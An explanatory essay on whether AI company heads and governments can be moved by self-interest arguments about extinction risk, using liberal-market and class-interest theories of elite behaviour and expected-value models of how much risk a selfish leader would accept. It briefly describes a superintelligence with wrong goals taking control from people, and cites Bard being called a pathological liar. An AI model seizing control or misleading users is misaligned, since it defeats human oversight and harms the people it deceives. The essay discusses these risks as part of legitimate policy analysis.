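# Whether powerful actors can be persuaded by arguments about their own self-interest in existential AI risk

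## The argument that AI catastrophe would also destroy the powerful

The self-interest argument is that powerful people should reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe because it would harm them too. A disaster that killed everyone would also kill company executives and heads of state. Some people conclude that the powerful will act once they understand the danger. Others answer that competition, wealth and position determine what powerful people do, whatever anyone tells them.

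The catastrophe in this argument is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The main worry is superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity, including scientific, economic and military ones. Developers train AI systems instead of programming them line by line, so they cannot simply write in the goals they want. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could take control from people, who would have no means of taking it back. Alignment is the problem of giving a system the right goals. *The Problem*, an essay on why AI could cause extinction, emphasizes that AI has no ceiling at the human level, so AI as general as a person would probably lead quickly to superintelligence. Estimates of the risk vary widely, sometimes even from the same person. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited living scientists in AI, said that in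 advising governments he would give a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within twenty years. In a question session in April 2024, he put the existential threat above 50%.

The heads of frontier companies, which develop the most capable AI models, have the most direct control over that work. *Letter to Heads of AI labs*, an open letter with figures from October 2025, names only fourteen recipients, among them Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Investors supply the companies' money, and boards can usually replace a chief executive. Governments can fund the work, restrict it or stop it, but by late 2026 the US government had done little to restrict it. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that legislation had largely stalled, with Republicans following President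 Trump in resisting regulation and Democrats due to take over both houses of Congress in January.

### "We're all in this together"

Alignment researcher Tamsin Leake made the argument very plainly in "We're all in this together", posted on the forum LessWrong on 5 December 2023. Leake argues that the future depends almost entirely on whether people learn how to align a superintelligence before someone builds one, and that everyone gets a utopia if they do and everyone dies if they don't.

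Leake then argues that money and rank are useless in either case, except for influencing which outcome arrives. The head of OpenAI would die like anyone else if things went badly, and would not get a noticeably better utopia if they went well. Leake concludes that the people speeding up the bad outcome are confused, rather than trading other people's lives for their own gain, and that changing their minds is "a matter of explaining, not of defeating". Leake concedes that politics and economics decide who gets a hearing with these leaders, and that the people around them bias what they believe, but maintains that the causes of the danger are "mistake theory reasons". The term comes from a 2018 Slate Star Codex blog post, *Conflict Vs. Mistake*, in which mistake theorists treat politics like medicine and conflict theorists treat it like war.

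*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) had already compared building dangerous AI to eating sand. The whole world coordinates on not eating sand, without treaties or inspectors, because almost nobody has an interest in eating it and almost everybody knows that. If AI were dangerous enough to be a bad bet for anyone who built it, good information might likewise be most of what is needed to stop people from building it. Grace also cautions that few people are that pessimistic about AI, a point Leake's post mostly leaves out. Someone who expects a decent chance of survival and a large prize for coming first might think the risk is worth taking.

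Several of the 65 comments under Leake's post disputed the claim that position will not matter. Some commenters expected money, or something like it, to survive into any realistic future. One pointed out that a company head whose AI was strong enough to shut out all competitors would collect a very large payoff, even if that AI fell well short of superintelligence. If leaders face the same death as everybody else but stand to win much more, they can rationally accept a risk that the public would refuse, and explaining the risk to them will not change that.

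In the main reply, a commenter accepted most of the argument but drew a different conclusion from it. The commenter agreed that practically nobody wants to die, and that the Chinese government could come to see the danger just as it would believe in an asteroid if shown the evidence. Everyone could therefore in principle cooperate on not building a superintelligence, but they could not cooperate on building an aligned one, because it would do what its designers intended, and one government's or company's utopia could be a nightmare for most other people. The commenter trusted none of the companies or states in the race with that power and proposed an international ban. Another commenter was less worried, because generosity would take almost nothing from someone with unlimited resources and the present leaders are probably not sadists. The answer was that such a person might forget about people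 who had no way to exert influence.

On this point the reply seems stronger than the post. A shared fear of death gives rivals a reason to agree to hold back, but it doesn't settle who should control the result if somebody goes ahead, which is what they are racing over. Persuading a minister that superintelligence could kill everyone also requires describing its power, and one commenter remarked that a machine that can topple governments within hours sounds like a weapon to acquire at once. The essay *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, whose title means roughly that spreading a true picture of the danger could lead to something worse than extinction, predicts that governments that understood AI accurately would use it to enforce their own superiority, and that wealthy people with the same understanding would use it for corporate revenue or dictatorship. This is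 only a forecast, but it describes how successfully explaining the risk could make the outcome worse.

### Five premises

For the self-interest argument to change what a powerful actor does, five things have to be true:

1. The catastrophe would reach the actor.
2. The actor can come to believe this.
3. The actor weighs it above the expected gains from carrying on.
4. The actor's own restraint lowers the risk.
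5. The actor is free to act on the conclusion.

Each can fail while the other four hold.

**The catastrophe would reach the actor.** Wealth insulates people from many disasters, but A. Nobody, a pseudonymous essayist, argues that it would not protect them from a hostile superintelligence. A bunker is useful in a disaster that its owner can wait out, but it depends on stored supplies, staff and air filters that somebody has to repair, and in this case there would be no habitable world to return to. This is hard to dispute for outright extinction, but not every AI catastrophe would cause extinction. In January 2026, Semafor reported that Amodei had warned both of AI seizing power for itself and of autocratic states using AI for repression. A permanent dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe for humanity but a triumph for whoever ran it, so the self-interest argument gives a leader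 who expects to be that person no reason to avoid it. Age is a smaller gap in the argument, since someone who expects to die within a few years loses little to a later extinction. Leake answered that very few people in that position have any say over superintelligence, and that Altman is not 70.

Accounts conflict on whether a powerful actor can come to believe that an AI catastrophe would destroy them too. Grace found AI risk easy to explain to drivers, a makeup artist and a therapist, and noted that the median machine-learning researcher in a survey gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, recalls that for years most policymakers and companies saw no reason for anything but a hands-off approach, because the AI they saw looked like one more consumer app. Both accounts may well be accurate, since the strangers Grace spoke to had nothing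 to lose by agreeing and didn't have to act on it.

**The actor thinks the risk outweighs the expected gains.** *Letter to Heads of AI labs* tries to compare the two from a company head's point of view, for the years up to 2030. It assumes a 25% chance that superintelligence arrives by then. If it does, the letter puts the chance of extinction at 30% and the chance that the winner of the race becomes a permanent world dictator at 40%. It gives the recipient a one-in-three chance of winning the race.

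| Outcome by 2030 | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 25% × 30% | 7.5% |
| The recipient becomes dictator | 25% × 40% × 33% | 3.3% |
| Someone else becomes dictator | the rest of 25% × 40% | 6.7% |

By the letter's estimates, extinction and life under somebody else's dictatorship are each more likely than victory. The writer would refuse the bet but admits that the estimates are guesswork. Probabilities alone also do not settle the matter, because a leader who valued absolute power a little more than twice as much as they feared death would take the bet if extinction and victory were the only outcomes considered. The letter's figures also put most of the probability on futures without superintelligence by 2030, in which the recipient may become extraordinarily rich.

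The argument assumes that the actor's own restraint lowers the risk. A reader of the letter said that quitting would cut the recipient's chance of dictatorship from 3.3% to zero, but asked how it would cut the chance of extinction. This looks to me like the most damaging objection to the letter.

The writer answered that a company head who quit could spend the time convincing friends and colleagues, or run for office to win a pause, but admitted that no detailed plan existed. In remarks that Grace quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, expected that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world about a year later. Grace replied that a year or two of delay is worth having, and guessed, without much evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant company leaders would bring a decent slowdown.

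The same dispute appears in the comments under Leake's post. One commenter compared AI developers to a traveller who would never sacrifice lives for a holiday in Bali but flies there anyway, because one person's flight makes almost no difference to the climate. Leake objected that nobody would knowingly choose to be rich now and dead in five years over a little less wealth and a utopia. That is true of someone who can choose between the two, but hardly anyone can, although the head of a leading company comes closer than a customer. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and by the societies that govern it. Yet Amodei took this as a reason to build AI carefully. A leader can accept that personal choices change the risk and still see staying in the race as the responsible choice.

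Powerful actors may not be free to slow AI development even if the argument persuades them. A chief executive needs a board and investors who will accept a slowdown, and a president needs the support of a legislature. As Quartz noted, Amodei has described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap". Boards are constrained too. OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss Altman and did so in November 2023, but it took him back within days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave.

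### What would count as success

People who say that a leader "gets it" may mean very different things. The weakest result of persuasion is that the actor privately accepts that the danger is real and personal. The next is a public statement, such as signing the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, as Hinton did. A stronger result is an action that sacrifices money, a competitive lead or power, such as holding back a finished model while rivals release theirs. The strongest is a commitment that a law, treaty or enforceable contract prevents the actor from dropping when it becomes inconvenient.

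Convincing powerful people of an argument is poor evidence that they will act on it. Grace observed that people are often already convinced but haven't let it affect their behaviour. A promise to act may also fall short of a binding commitment. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, some protesters ask chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else pauses too. A chief executive who agreed would have made a public statement, but it would become binding only if someone could check that the others had paused and then enforce the promise.

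The grades also need not come in order, since a law can bind a company whose head believes none of this. Such a law is a form of pressure, which changes the consequences actors face and can leave their beliefs unchanged, whereas persuasion changes what they think their interests require. Grace lists convincing researchers and funders to stop separately from getting them to stop "even if they don't agree with you", through negotiation, payment or public reproof. *Letter to Heads of AI labs* openly supports shutting the companies down by force, while making one last attempt to persuade their leaders to close them voluntarily.

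Moral appeals are different again, because they concern harm to other people. When Grace writes that AI researchers have no moral right to endanger the world, her point applies even to a researcher who would personally survive, though a purely selfish actor could ignore it. The letter combines moral and selfish appeals, presenting the recipient's own odds alongside a comparison of extinction to a hundred world wars. If a recipient quit after reading it, that would therefore not show that self-interest was the reason.

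Motives are just as mixed in real cases. In September 2026 the Otago Daily Times ran the headline *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of human extinction*. Those lawmakers may have feared for their own lives or for their constituents'. They may also have been thinking of the midterm elections two months later, when, Stanton reported, voters expressed their unhappiness with AI.

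## Liberal-market and class-interest models of elite behaviour

Whether explaining the danger could change a chief executive's plans depends on what moves powerful people in general. In the liberal-market model, elites are separate, broadly rational actors who change course when information or incentives show them where their interest lies. In the class-interest model, their conduct follows from their economic position and from competition, and argument alone seldom persuades them to act against these pressures. Both models are much older than AI and were first stated with conditions that people now tend to leave out.

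### Smith, Tocqueville and the pluralists

Adam Smith gave the liberal-market model its most famous image in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) when he observed that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker, rather than to their kindness. The "invisible hand" appears later in the book, in a passage about merchants who invest at home because they think their money is safer there. They want only security and profit, but they also increase the country's output. None of them has to understand the public good, because prices make it profitable to do what is useful.

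But these merchants respond to gains and losses that reach them personally, and usually soon. If a factory's smoke ruins somebody else's washing, the owner's accounts don't show the damage. Economists now call such a cost an externality, and the usual liberal remedy is a tax or legal liability that makes the owner pay. Smith had little faith in merchants as a group. He wrote that people in the same trade seldom meet without plotting against the public, and he advised lawmakers to be very suspicious of any regulation merchants proposed.

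Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, described something closer to the self-interest argument. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he reported that Americans explained almost everything they did by "self-interest rightly understood", the idea that people serve themselves by helping others and giving up some immediate advantage. Unlike Smith's merchants, these Americans had to see past the immediate gain. Tocqueville thought the doctrine reliably led people to make small daily sacrifices, but not great ones. Giving up the lead in AI would be a very large sacrifice by most people's standards, so his Americans are weak evidence that a company head would make it. Someone who fully accepts the self-interest argument would reply that it is no sacrifice, because company heads couldn't enjoy the money if AI killed them.

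Political scientists known as pluralists argued that different people hold power over different issues. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl studied decisions about urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut. Different people got their way in each area, and hardly anyone apart from the mayor had much influence in all three. If national politics works like this, the powerful have no single position to defend, and persuading one senator or investor can make a difference. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that Dahl's method could detect power only over questions that had come up for decision, so it would miss a group that kept a question off the agenda.

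### The "race to the top"

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, offers the most developed version of the liberal-market model in AI. He and his colleagues founded the company on a theory he calls "Race to the Top", which he compares to Smith's invisible hand. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and people who care about that practice come to work there. Amodei asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was their reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes create the same pressure, and rivals can copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Amodei distinguishes all this from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

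The comparison with Smith is a good one, because a rival's chief executive could respond to losing engineers without believing any of the arguments about extinction. But this also means that if the race to the top works, it is evidence that incentives change companies' behaviour, not that explanation does. Persuasion matters only at the start, when some company has to adopt the practice before anyone knows whether it will benefit from doing so.

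How far the mechanism reaches depends on how much a company gives up by adopting the practice. Publishing a risk assessment takes fairly little effort, recruits can see it, and a rival that copies it loses little. But if a company holds back a finished model for six months, a rival that refuses to do the same gains customers and may lose only a few applicants. Engineers who value caution may also want to work on the strongest model. Amodei acknowledges that the leading company has the most influence over the others, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and, in the same essay, asks for legislation to limit the pace of development, so he evidently doesn't expect market incentives to slow the industry by themselves. His evidence for the mechanism is his first-hand experience of recruiting, but his company was founded on the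 theory.

### Competition as compulsion

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx argued that self-interest would not lead employers to shorten the working day. Employers in Victorian Britain worked people so hard that many died young, and the cost of replacing them seemed to give employers a reason to reduce hours. Marx answered that any particular employer could replace workers cheaply as long as somebody else had raised them. He quoted the economist John Elliott Cairnes, who wrote that planters in Georgia could work enslaved people to death because they could buy more from Virginia and Kentucky. Marx wrote that London's bakeries had a similar supply of German immigrants.

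Marx compared the system to a stock-market swindle in which everyone knows a crash must come, but hopes it will fall on his neighbour after his own gold is safe. He wrote that the prospect of the "final depopulation of the human race" moved capital as little as the chance of the earth falling into the sun. He thought the good or ill will of individual capitalists made little difference, because competition confronted each of them with "external coercive laws". A kind employer who was alone in shortening the working day would lose business to a harsher one.

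But owners sometimes ask for limits on themselves, and Marx gives two examples. Early in 1863, 26 pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for a law on children's working hours. They said they deplored the existing conditions but could not prevent them by agreement among manufacturers. Cotton manufacturers in Blackburn did agree to shorten hours while raw cotton was expensive, and their agreement ran until November 1871. The wealthier firms, which combined spinning with weaving, took advantage of the reduced output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small employers then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign.

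A class can therefore want the state to impose rules that no single member could afford to adopt alone. When the head of an AI company asks for regulation, the request is consistent with both the class-interest model and a sincere change of mind. The Blackburn case also suggests that it matters which companies want the law, because the small employers there had lost ground under the voluntary arrangement, while the firms that had profited from it had no such reason to want it replaced.

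A liberal economist would accept much of this, but would call it a collective-action problem and might model it as a prisoner's dilemma. The liberal-market remedy assumes that a government will impose the limit once it understands the problem, while the class-interest model gives reasons to doubt that governments are free to do so.

### Why governments depend on investors

Marxists disagreed about those reasons. In *The State in Capitalist Society* (1969), Ralph Miliband emphasized personal ties. Ministers, judges and senior officials tended to come from the same families and schools as company directors, met them socially and shared their view of the world. Nicos Poulantzas replied that a state in a capitalist economy would serve capital even if its officials had no such ties. He argued that it might have to overrule individual capitalists to do so, which required what he called relative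 autonomy. Miliband objected that this account left officials almost no room to make a difference.

The dispute matters in practice to anyone who wants to warn the powerful about AI. If Miliband was right, the president's advisers and friends matter a great deal. On Poulantzas's view, convincing a minister changes little, because that minister and any successor would face the same pressures.

Poulantzas had not explained very clearly where the pressures came from. The sociologist Fred Block offered a mechanism in a 1977 essay, later republished by the socialist magazine Jacobin as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*. Block argued that capitalists know their own business interests but not what the system as a whole requires. The people who run the government have to think more broadly because they may lose power if the economy fails. Tax revenue and public support both depend on economic activity,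 which in turn depends on private investment. Investors therefore have a veto that they can exercise without meeting, or even agreeing, with one another. Each decides whether the country looks like a good place to put money, and if enough of them decide that it doesn't, the government loses revenue and support. Block treats lobbying and campaign donations as secondary.

Business confidence, as Block uses the term, is a narrow judgment about markets. Investors ask whether taxes will rise or officials will interfere, but usually not whether a policy protects capitalism in the long run. They could therefore punish a government for an AI safety law that might save their lives, without any of them having decided that the risk was worth it. Block allowed for exceptions, such as major wars, when military production keeps the economy going and private investment matters less, and deep depressions,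 when investors have already withdrawn much of what they could. A government might similarly find it easier to restrict AI after a serious accident than before one.

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist who had written with Dahl and helped to develop pluralism, reached a similar conclusion from the liberal side, without relying on a Marxist account of history. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he argued that business has a "privileged position" in democracies. Companies make decisions that the public depends on, such as where to build and how many people to employ, and governments have to offer inducements because they can't simply order companies to do these things. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* later used the idea to interpret Elon Musk's dealings with the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla built a factory.

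Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, examined the theory with a formal model and found it half right. With suitable taxes and transfers in place, a government could redistribute almost any share of consumption from owners to wage earners without reducing investment. But investment could fall while owners were expecting the policy, before it took effect.

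An owner with $100 of profit can spend it now, or invest it at 10% and spend $110 next year. If the government taxes spending at 40% in both years, the choice is between $60 now and $66 later, so investing still returns 10%. If the owner expects the tax to start only next year, the choice is between $100 now and $66 later, and investing makes no sense. The difficult time for a government is therefore between announcing a policy and enforcing it. A planned limit on AI training may create a different danger during that time, since a company that expects the limit next year has a reason to train as much as possible before then.

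The historical evidence also points to a real but loose constraint. In *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, Swank studied 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984. Governments tended to reduce the tax burden on companies when business investment was low, especially in economic crises, but the effect was small and left them with choices. These findings concern taxes, and a government might treat a limit on one industry quite differently. Skocpol (1980), writing about the New Deal, argued that Marxists of all kinds had given too little weight to state and party organizations, which affect political outcomes independently. On that view, who runs a ministry and how well it works can matter even when investors are hostile.

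### Choosing control over profit

In all these theories, business people are mostly trying to make money, but the Polish economist Michal Kalecki thought they sometimes put other aims first. In "Political Aspects of Full Employment" (1943), he wrote that business leaders valued discipline in the factories and political stability more than profits. He thought this was why they would oppose government spending to end unemployment, even though it would raise their profits by giving customers more to spend. Employers would lose their hold over workers because, as The Political Quarterly's *Rediscovering Kalecki* explains, the threat of dismissal counts for little when people can easily find another job.

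Kalecki's account breaks more sharply with the liberal-market model than Marx's account of competition does. In Marx's account, employers would accept a shorter day if the law bound everybody, because their relative positions would stay the same. Kalecki's employers would refuse even a policy that made all of them richer if it threatened their control. If AI executives resemble them, showing that a pause would leave every company better off might not persuade them, because a pause also gives regulators authority over decisions that executives now make. Kalecki expected business in a democracy to support milder measures instead, such as encouragement for private investment. An AI company that welcomed government money for safety research but fought a licensing system would fit this pattern.

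A liberal could reply that employers who resist full employment may just be thinking about profits further ahead, since workers who don't fear dismissal will eventually demand higher wages. Control and long-run profit are hard to separate in ordinary business. They are easier to separate when a danger could kill the owners, because no later profit could make up for their deaths. If an executive still put control first, the liberal-market model could explain that only as an error or a gamble.

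### "Capitalism versus humanity"

In the Jacobin essay *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) applies the class-interest model to extinction. The essay describes AI companies racing to make their systems more powerful without knowing how to control them, and concludes that "it's capitalism versus humanity". Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and gained nearly $1 trillion in market value in the year after ChatGPT came out. Google responded to Microsoft's new search engine by declaring a "code red" and rushing out Bard, a chatbot that some Google employees had called a pathological liar. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said that with competition this intense he didn't think intentions particularly mattered.

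A developer at a leading laboratory gave Lovely an account close to Marx's. According to the developer, the people running these laboratories generally believe that AI will make money unnecessary, so they seek profit mainly to attract funding. Their investors then press them for profit. If this is accurate, a company can behave as though it wants money above all else even when its leader cares little about money. In a related case, DeepMind's founders grew worried about what Google, which owned the company, would do with their inventions, and tried to break away in 2017. Google raised their pay and they stayed.

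Lovely also cites Altman's brief dismissal from OpenAI. The board's legal duty was to humanity, not to investors, but the staff could credibly threaten to leave because Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Many employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because his dismissal had interrupted a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at $86 billion. The episode is good evidence about who could control OpenAI but weaker evidence about extinction risk, because, as Lovely reports, the board seems to have acted out of distrust of Altman rather than immediate worry about safety.

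Critics of the essay pointed out that the Soviet Union had no capitalists but still took reckless risks. It built nuclear and biological weapons, and in 1980 it spent a larger share of its national income on research than the United States did. It also had disasters at Chernobyl and at Sverdlovsk, where anthrax leaked from a military laboratory. China's government now directs a good deal of investment into AI for security and national strength, and would probably want powerful AI under any economic system.

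The usual answer is that capitalism still speeds up the race. Owners expect to profit personally from buying more computers, whereas an official in a planned economy would gain little from spending a fifth of the national income on them. Governments also have stability and popularity to protect, and a company can more easily leave the rest of society to bear the risk. These are reasonable arguments about speed, but they don't show that a state would be careful with what it built. The class-interest model might be better if it dropped the word "capitalism" and referred to anyone whose position depends on staying ahead of a rival. It would then cover Soviet ministries, but it would no longer imply that public ownership solves the problem.

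Block (1987) himself moved some way in that direction in *Revising State Theory*, treating the people who run the state as historical actors in their own right, whose interest in their own power need not match what business wants. On this view, ministers who see AI as a source of military strength might push for it even when no investor has asked them to.

The alliances over AI policy are also hard to explain with the class-interest model. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of Lovely's later book *Obsolete*, repeats his observation that Musk has sided with a large service workers' union against the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, has agreed with Susan Rice, who was Obama's national security adviser. Pluralists would expect these mixed alliances. A defender of the class-interest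 model can reply that Musk and Andreessen have different interests because they own different things. That may be true, but it explains the split only if someone can say beforehand which investments should lead to which position, since otherwise the model would fit any position a billionaire took.

### A disaster that no class survives

Most of the evidence for the class-interest model comes from harms that fell on other people. Factory owners did not work fifteen-hour days themselves, and they could replace workers who died. Extinction would remove both protections, because it would kill the owners too and leave no one to hire. It would also leave nowhere safe to keep their wealth. Marx's swindlers can hope to cash out before the crash, but someone who expects superintelligence within five years cannot sensibly plan to do the same.

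Taken strictly, the class-interest model implies that owners as a class should want to prevent extinction, much as the potters wanted a law. If they don't act, it must be because they fail to act as a class, don't believe the danger is real, or think the gamble is worth taking. Block attributes the failure to act together to the fact that nobody in business has the job of looking after capitalism as a whole, and the people who come closest to having it are in government. On this account, governments should start to worry about extinction before companies do, though they would still have to placate investors.

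Each owner may also be relying on somebody else to intervene. Nolan's *Capitalists Implicitly Expect Us to Save Them From Themselves* describes this in a debate about jobs. The financial firm Citadel had argued that AI was unlikely to wreck the economy because democratic governments would respond with regulation and changes in taxes and spending. Yet Citadel's owner, Ken Griffin, is one of the largest Republican donors, and Nolan notes that AI companies were spending heavily on the midterm elections to head off regulation. Capitalists were relying on government intervention while funding efforts to prevent it. Nolan's subject is inequality, but a company head who assumes that the government will stop AI before it becomes lethal, while lobbying against its power to do so, would be making the same mistake. Nolan adds that the rich would gain more than they think from accepting limits, which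 is itself a self-interest argument.

Individual incentives can also keep people working on AI they believe is dangerous. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers an OpenAI researcher who understands the danger. Leaving would probably not prevent the disaster, because OpenAI or Google would carry on, while staying brings a six- or seven-figure salary and perhaps some power if everyone survives. But Yudkowsky and Soares, who are about as worried as anyone, think this explanation is overdone. They mention it partly because some people at AI companies say that the race is inevitable and that they may as well enjoy it. Such a person may be describing a real trap or making an excuse, and we can't tell which from the incentives alone.

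The people in charge are also unusual. Lovely points out that many people became convinced that AI could destroy humanity, but only the most ambitious and risk-tolerant of them started companies to build it. If so, economic position explains only part of their behaviour, since a different person in the same job might have quit. A few influential figures don't regard the end of humanity as a loss. Google's co-founder Larry Page has called superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution", and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the training method called reinforcement learning, told Lovely that biological extinction was not the point. The self-interest argument would do little to persuade someone who sincerely believes this, although Sutton and Page are not typical of people who run companies.

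A class, like a would-be dictator, could benefit from a catastrophe that people survive. Butterick warns in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI could wear down democracy by concentrating capital, perhaps irreversibly, even if it works as intended and nobody misuses it. The owners of that capital would have much less reason to object to this than to extinction. Persuading them that the risk of extinction is high might lead them to support technical safety work but leave them content with the concentration of power.

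### Where the predictions differ

Some conduct fits both models and so cannot test between them. Private agreement and signed statements require little sacrifice, so even a firm believer in the class-interest model should expect them. Support for a law that binds every company also fits both models, as the potters showed. The most informative evidence is a significant sacrifice that a leader makes after hearing an argument, when no new law, scandal or loss of customers explains it. A single case would not refute the class-interest model, which predicts that such sacrifices are rare, but a regular pattern would.

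Hardly any theory of elites would predict that the makers of the next AI system would switch it on if everyone could see that it would certainly kill them. But the evidence is likely to be partial and open to dispute, and the models disagree about how powerful people would respond to evidence of that kind.

| What happens | Liberal-market model | Class-interest model |
|---|---|---|
| Experts brief a leader privately | A leader who finds the case convincing changes plans, sometimes at a real cost | The leader may agree and even say so publicly, but spending and release dates stay much the same |
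| The evidence of danger becomes stronger | Leaders slow down roughly in step with the evidence | Leaders dispute the evidence or call it manageable while racing still pays, and stop only when the danger to themselves is close and undeniable |
| Rivals hold back | Others follow, because restraint now costs them less | The strongest companies use the opening to expand, unless someone can enforce the restraint |
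| Legislators propose a binding law | Leaders who accept the danger support effective rules, including rules that constrain their own company | Companies support rules that spread costs evenly or protect their lead, and resist rules that transfer control to outsiders |
| Something threatens a leader's profits or position | The leader weighs the loss against the danger and may accept it | The leader reacts faster and more forcefully than to any briefing, and may refuse a safer arrangement in order to keep control |

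## How much risk a purely selfish decision-maker would accept

A purely selfish leader who is convinced that AI could kill them might still have a good reason to build it. They will die eventually anyway, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most diseases and slow ageing. Whether such gains are worth the risk depends mostly on how long the leader would otherwise live and what they expect AI to give them.

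### The cutoff

Suppose that building the AI kills the actor with probability p. Let V0 be the value of the rest of their life without AI and V1 its value if AI goes well, and count death as zero. Refusing to build is then worth V0, and building is worth (1 − p) × V1 on average. The two are equal when p reaches

p* = 1 − V0/V1

An actor who simply maximizes expected value builds if the risk is below this cutoff and refuses if it is above.

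Both values can be measured in years of life. People usually care somewhat less about distant years, so at a discount rate of 2% a year, the next T years are worth (1 − e^(−0.02T)) / 0.02 years lived now. If AI would add 75 healthy years, then for a 60-year-old with 25 years left, V0 is 19.7 and V1 is 43.2, so the cutoff is about 54%. For a 25-year-old with 60 years left, the values are 34.9 and 46.6, and the cutoff is about 25%. The older person's cutoff is higher because they have less to lose and the extra years would start sooner.

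The US president turned 80 in June 2026. A purely selfish 80-year-old with eight years left to live would accept a risk of about 82%, although Leake thought age hardly mattered.

These cutoffs are higher than many estimates of the danger. Hinton's figure for governments was 10%. Amodei put the risk at 10–25% in a 2023 interview, which *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) cites as evidence that company heads know what they are risking. Someone of about Amodei's age, with 40 years left, has a cutoff of 39%, so they could put the risk at 25% and still build.

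Explaining the danger to such a person changes their decision only if it raises their estimate of the risk above the cutoff, and an increase from 5% to 20% wouldn't do that. Safety research can also backfire, because a technique that reduced the risk from 60% to 40% might lead a 60-year-old to launch a system they would otherwise have held back.

The results depend heavily on the 75 extra years. If AI brings wealth but not a longer life, V1/V0 depends only on how much better each remaining year gets. Someone who is already rich might expect their life to get 5% better, which gives a cutoff of about 5% at any age.

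The cutoff also falls if the actor can get the same benefit more safely by waiting. The value of waiting then replaces V0, the value of a life without AI, in the formula. Suppose a ten-year delay would reduce the risk to 5%. For the 60-year-old, waiting is worth 9.1 for the ten years plus 95% of 34.2 for everything afterwards, or 41.5 in total. That is nearly as much as the 43.2 from immediate success, so they should refuse to build now if the risk of doing so is above about 4%.

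| What AI offers | 25-year-old, 60 years left | 60-year-old, 25 years left | 80-year-old, 8 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 extra years | 25% | 54% | 82% |
| Life 5% better, but no longer | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 75 extra years, also available in ten years at 5% risk | 4% | 4% | 82% |

The 80-year-old's cutoff does not move because they would not live to see the safer version. The example treats lifespans as certain, which makes waiting look slightly better than it is. If the 60-year-old has a 10% chance of dying during the delay, their cutoff rises to about 12%. That is still far below 54%, so "wait, and you will probably get this anyway" is a much stronger appeal to self-interest than "this might kill you".

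### Money and longer life

The economist Charles Jones (2023) studied the same trade-off for society as a whole in *The A.I. Dilemma*. Everyone in his model is alike and faces the same chance of dying, so his cutoff for a one-time risk has the same form as p*. He added a careful treatment of how much extra consumption is worth.

The risk a purely selfish decision-maker would accept depends on γ, which measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, without limit. If γ is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling. Jones sets the scale for well-being using US policy figures, in which a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption. With γ at 2, an average American then has a well-being of 6, and infinite wealth would raise it only to 7.

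In Jones's first model, society chooses how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. Society should keep running it while the growth is worth more than the lives at risk. At the start, a 1% risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption, so running the AI is worthwhile. As people get richer, they value their lives more, and eventually society should stop. With log utility, it should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk has reached one in three. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead, it is as bad as losing 12% of consumption from the start, and society should never run the AI. Jones says he made up these yearly risks, so they illustrate the reasoning and do not estimate the danger.

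In his second model, the risk occurs once, at launch, and AI can reduce deaths from other causes. Halving the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5% would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| What AI brings | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
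| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

The prospect of longer life greatly changes how much risk a selfish person would accept because it is measured in the same units as the danger. Avoiding cancer and avoiding a hostile AI both prevent death, whereas extra consumption soon adds little to well-being. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) remarks that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television.

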